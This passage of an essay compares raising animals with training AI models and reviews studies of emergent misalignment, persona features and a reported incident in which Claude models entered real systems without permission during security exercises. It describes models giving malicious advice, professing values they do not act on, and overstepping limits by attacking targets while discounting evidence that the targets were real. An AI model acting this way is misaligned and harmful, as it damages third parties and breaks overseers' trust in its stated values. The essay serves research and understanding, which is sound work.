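This result is less strange than the figure of 2 per cent suggests. The other 8,028 assignments fitted both motives, so all the examples that distinguished between them went against the model's early teaching. Still, a company can't check every example in a huge training set, and a few bad ones could have a large effect if the rest don't bear on the same question. Most of the experiments used a single training run in a very simple world, and the researchers accept that leading companies may have better methods.

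The model that had mostly abandoned the charter still endorsed it in conversation about as often as before. Someone who judged its character by talking to it would have missed the change, much as Nim's teachers didn't notice that they were prompting him. In a related experiment, a model sometimes quoted the charter in its reasoning and then picked the cheapest crew anyway.

Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, found a similar gap between words and conduct. They used documents to teach a model a belief that they hoped would protect it from the effects of later bad training. The model defended the belief even in a debate, but after the bad training it misbehaved across a wide range of tests and did worse than models that had never read the documents.

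Early teaching can therefore guide a model when later training leaves room for more than one motive. It seems to have much less influence when later training favors one of them. A chimpanzee's temperament is harder to change, as its owners found, but that also means nobody could accidentally reverse it with 164 examples.

### Narrow training that spreads

Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that bad training on one subject can change a model's behavior on many others. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests with answers that contained undisclosed security flaws. The model then gave malicious replies to questions unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

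Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI reproduced the result in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They also got the same effect by training models on wrong advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. When asked how to make money fast, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank. Training on correct advice about the same subjects did not have this effect.

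Wang's team also tested whether a better upbringing, in the form of safety training, protects a model from becoming misaligned. They trained the ordinary GPT-4o and a version without safety training on the bad advice, and both became misaligned to a similar degree. Safety training did help when they used reinforcement learning to reward bad answers. They think this is probably because a model learns from its own attempts in reinforcement learning, so its existing habits affect what it learns next.

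The misalignment that came from the flawed code seemed easy to undo, since fine-tuning on 200 harmless examples fully suppressed it. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) reports that in three other models, a second round of training on good examples left misalignment low for most combinations of bad and good material.

A later study gives a reason for caution, because some of what looked like a change of character in a model was a response to the length of the answers. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 14 billion weights on bad financial advice, then good advice, then bad again. The model seemed to recover after only about 40 good examples and to resist the second round of bad ones. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. Once the team made the lengths similar, most of the rapid recovery disappeared and the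 model could go bad again.

Emergent misalignment isn't inevitable. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open-source models, both large, and stopping the training early usually avoided it. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), the measured rate can also change substantially when a different judge scores the same answers, and researchers still disagree about why the effects of narrow training spread so far.

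One explanation is that pretraining teaches a model to write in the voices of many characters, and fine-tuning makes some of them more prominent. Wang and colleagues found a pattern of activity inside GPT-4o that corresponded to a toxic character. Strengthening it made a normal model malicious, and weakening it made a misaligned one behave better. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) traced similar patterns in other models to text about villains and domination, but fine-tuning on that text didn't reliably make a model misaligned.

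If this explanation is right, good fine-tuning may make a villainous character less likely to appear without removing it. Travis had one temperament, however well or badly his owner understood it. A language model may have learned many characters, and fine-tuning it on a few thousand examples can change which one users encounter.

Good conduct can spread too. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) rewarded a model for beneficial behaviour in realistic situations. The model also behaved better in areas outside its training, and the gains held up when testers pressured it to misbehave. This is the most encouraging of these results for anyone who hopes to raise a model well, although the researchers used rewards rather than affection.

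### Recklessness during security tests

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published by Anthropic in September 2026, covers four cases in which Claude models got into other organisations' computer systems without permission during security exercises. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a faulty set-up had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic concluded that the models had pursued their assigned tasks recklessly and had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real.

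Researchers tested the second point by showing a single piece of that evidence to fresh copies of one model, without the history of the task. The copies were much more likely to recognise that a system was real than the model had been while working. Another model stopped once it realised its target was real. But when researchers restarted it from earlier points in the record, it usually carried on, so its decision to stop may have been luck.

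Kutasov and colleagues say Anthropic has used their methods on every model it has released since Claude Opus 4.5, which never misbehaved in the blackmail test or others like it. The incidents included later released models, so this training evidently didn't prevent them, and Anthropic's checks before release gave no warning. The exercises were unusual because the models were told to attack a target and the normal safeguards were absent. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use. In a simulation of the worst incident, the model involved took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 per cent of the time.

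The models' behavior was very different from an animal's fear or aggression. Mantacore attacked within moments of an awkward turn on stage, whereas the models worked for 10 to 34 hours at a stretch, writing out their reasoning as they went. Nothing had startled or cornered them, and Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task. They were more like a cat stalking a rat than a frightened cat, but even that comparison is loose, because the harm was a by-product of the task.

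In one respect the models behaved more like the carers than the animals. Sandra Herold had reasons to believe that Travis was safe and gave too little weight to warnings that he wasn't. The models had a task to finish and favoured whatever interpretation let them continue. Comforting an animal may calm its fear, but the models' behaviour didn't come from fear.

Clear information did help. The most reckless model stopped when researchers gave it unmistakable evidence that it was on the real internet. Another model was much less likely to carry out the attack when they added signs that nobody had authorised it. But weaker hints made little difference to the most reckless model, so people can't count on a model to work out the truth for itself.

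### The missing test of a relationship

None of these studies tests whether a relationship with a particular person restrains an AI. The studies changed what models read, which answers earned rewards or what the models knew about their situation. In the security incidents, the models worked with no person in the conversation, so those cases can't show whether a trusted person's presence would have helped.

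Training a model to be kind is different from forming a bond with it. A well-trained model might treat everyone well, including strangers. A bond, if a model can have one, should change how the model treats one particular person, as Gua's did when she clung to Winthrop.

Researchers could test this with two identical copies of one model. They could give one copy a long record of friendly work with a particular person, and the other an equally long and friendly record of work with somebody else. Both copies would then get a task they could finish only by harming the first person. If the copy with her record avoided harming her more often, the difference would be due to the relationship, since both copies had the same training and equally friendly records. If both avoided it equally often, their restraint would be due to their training or to the friendly tone of the records.

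The researchers would have to make the temptation strong, or both copies might hold back anyway. They would also need to repeat the test with a stranger as the possible victim, because Travis's bond with Herold didn't protect Nash.
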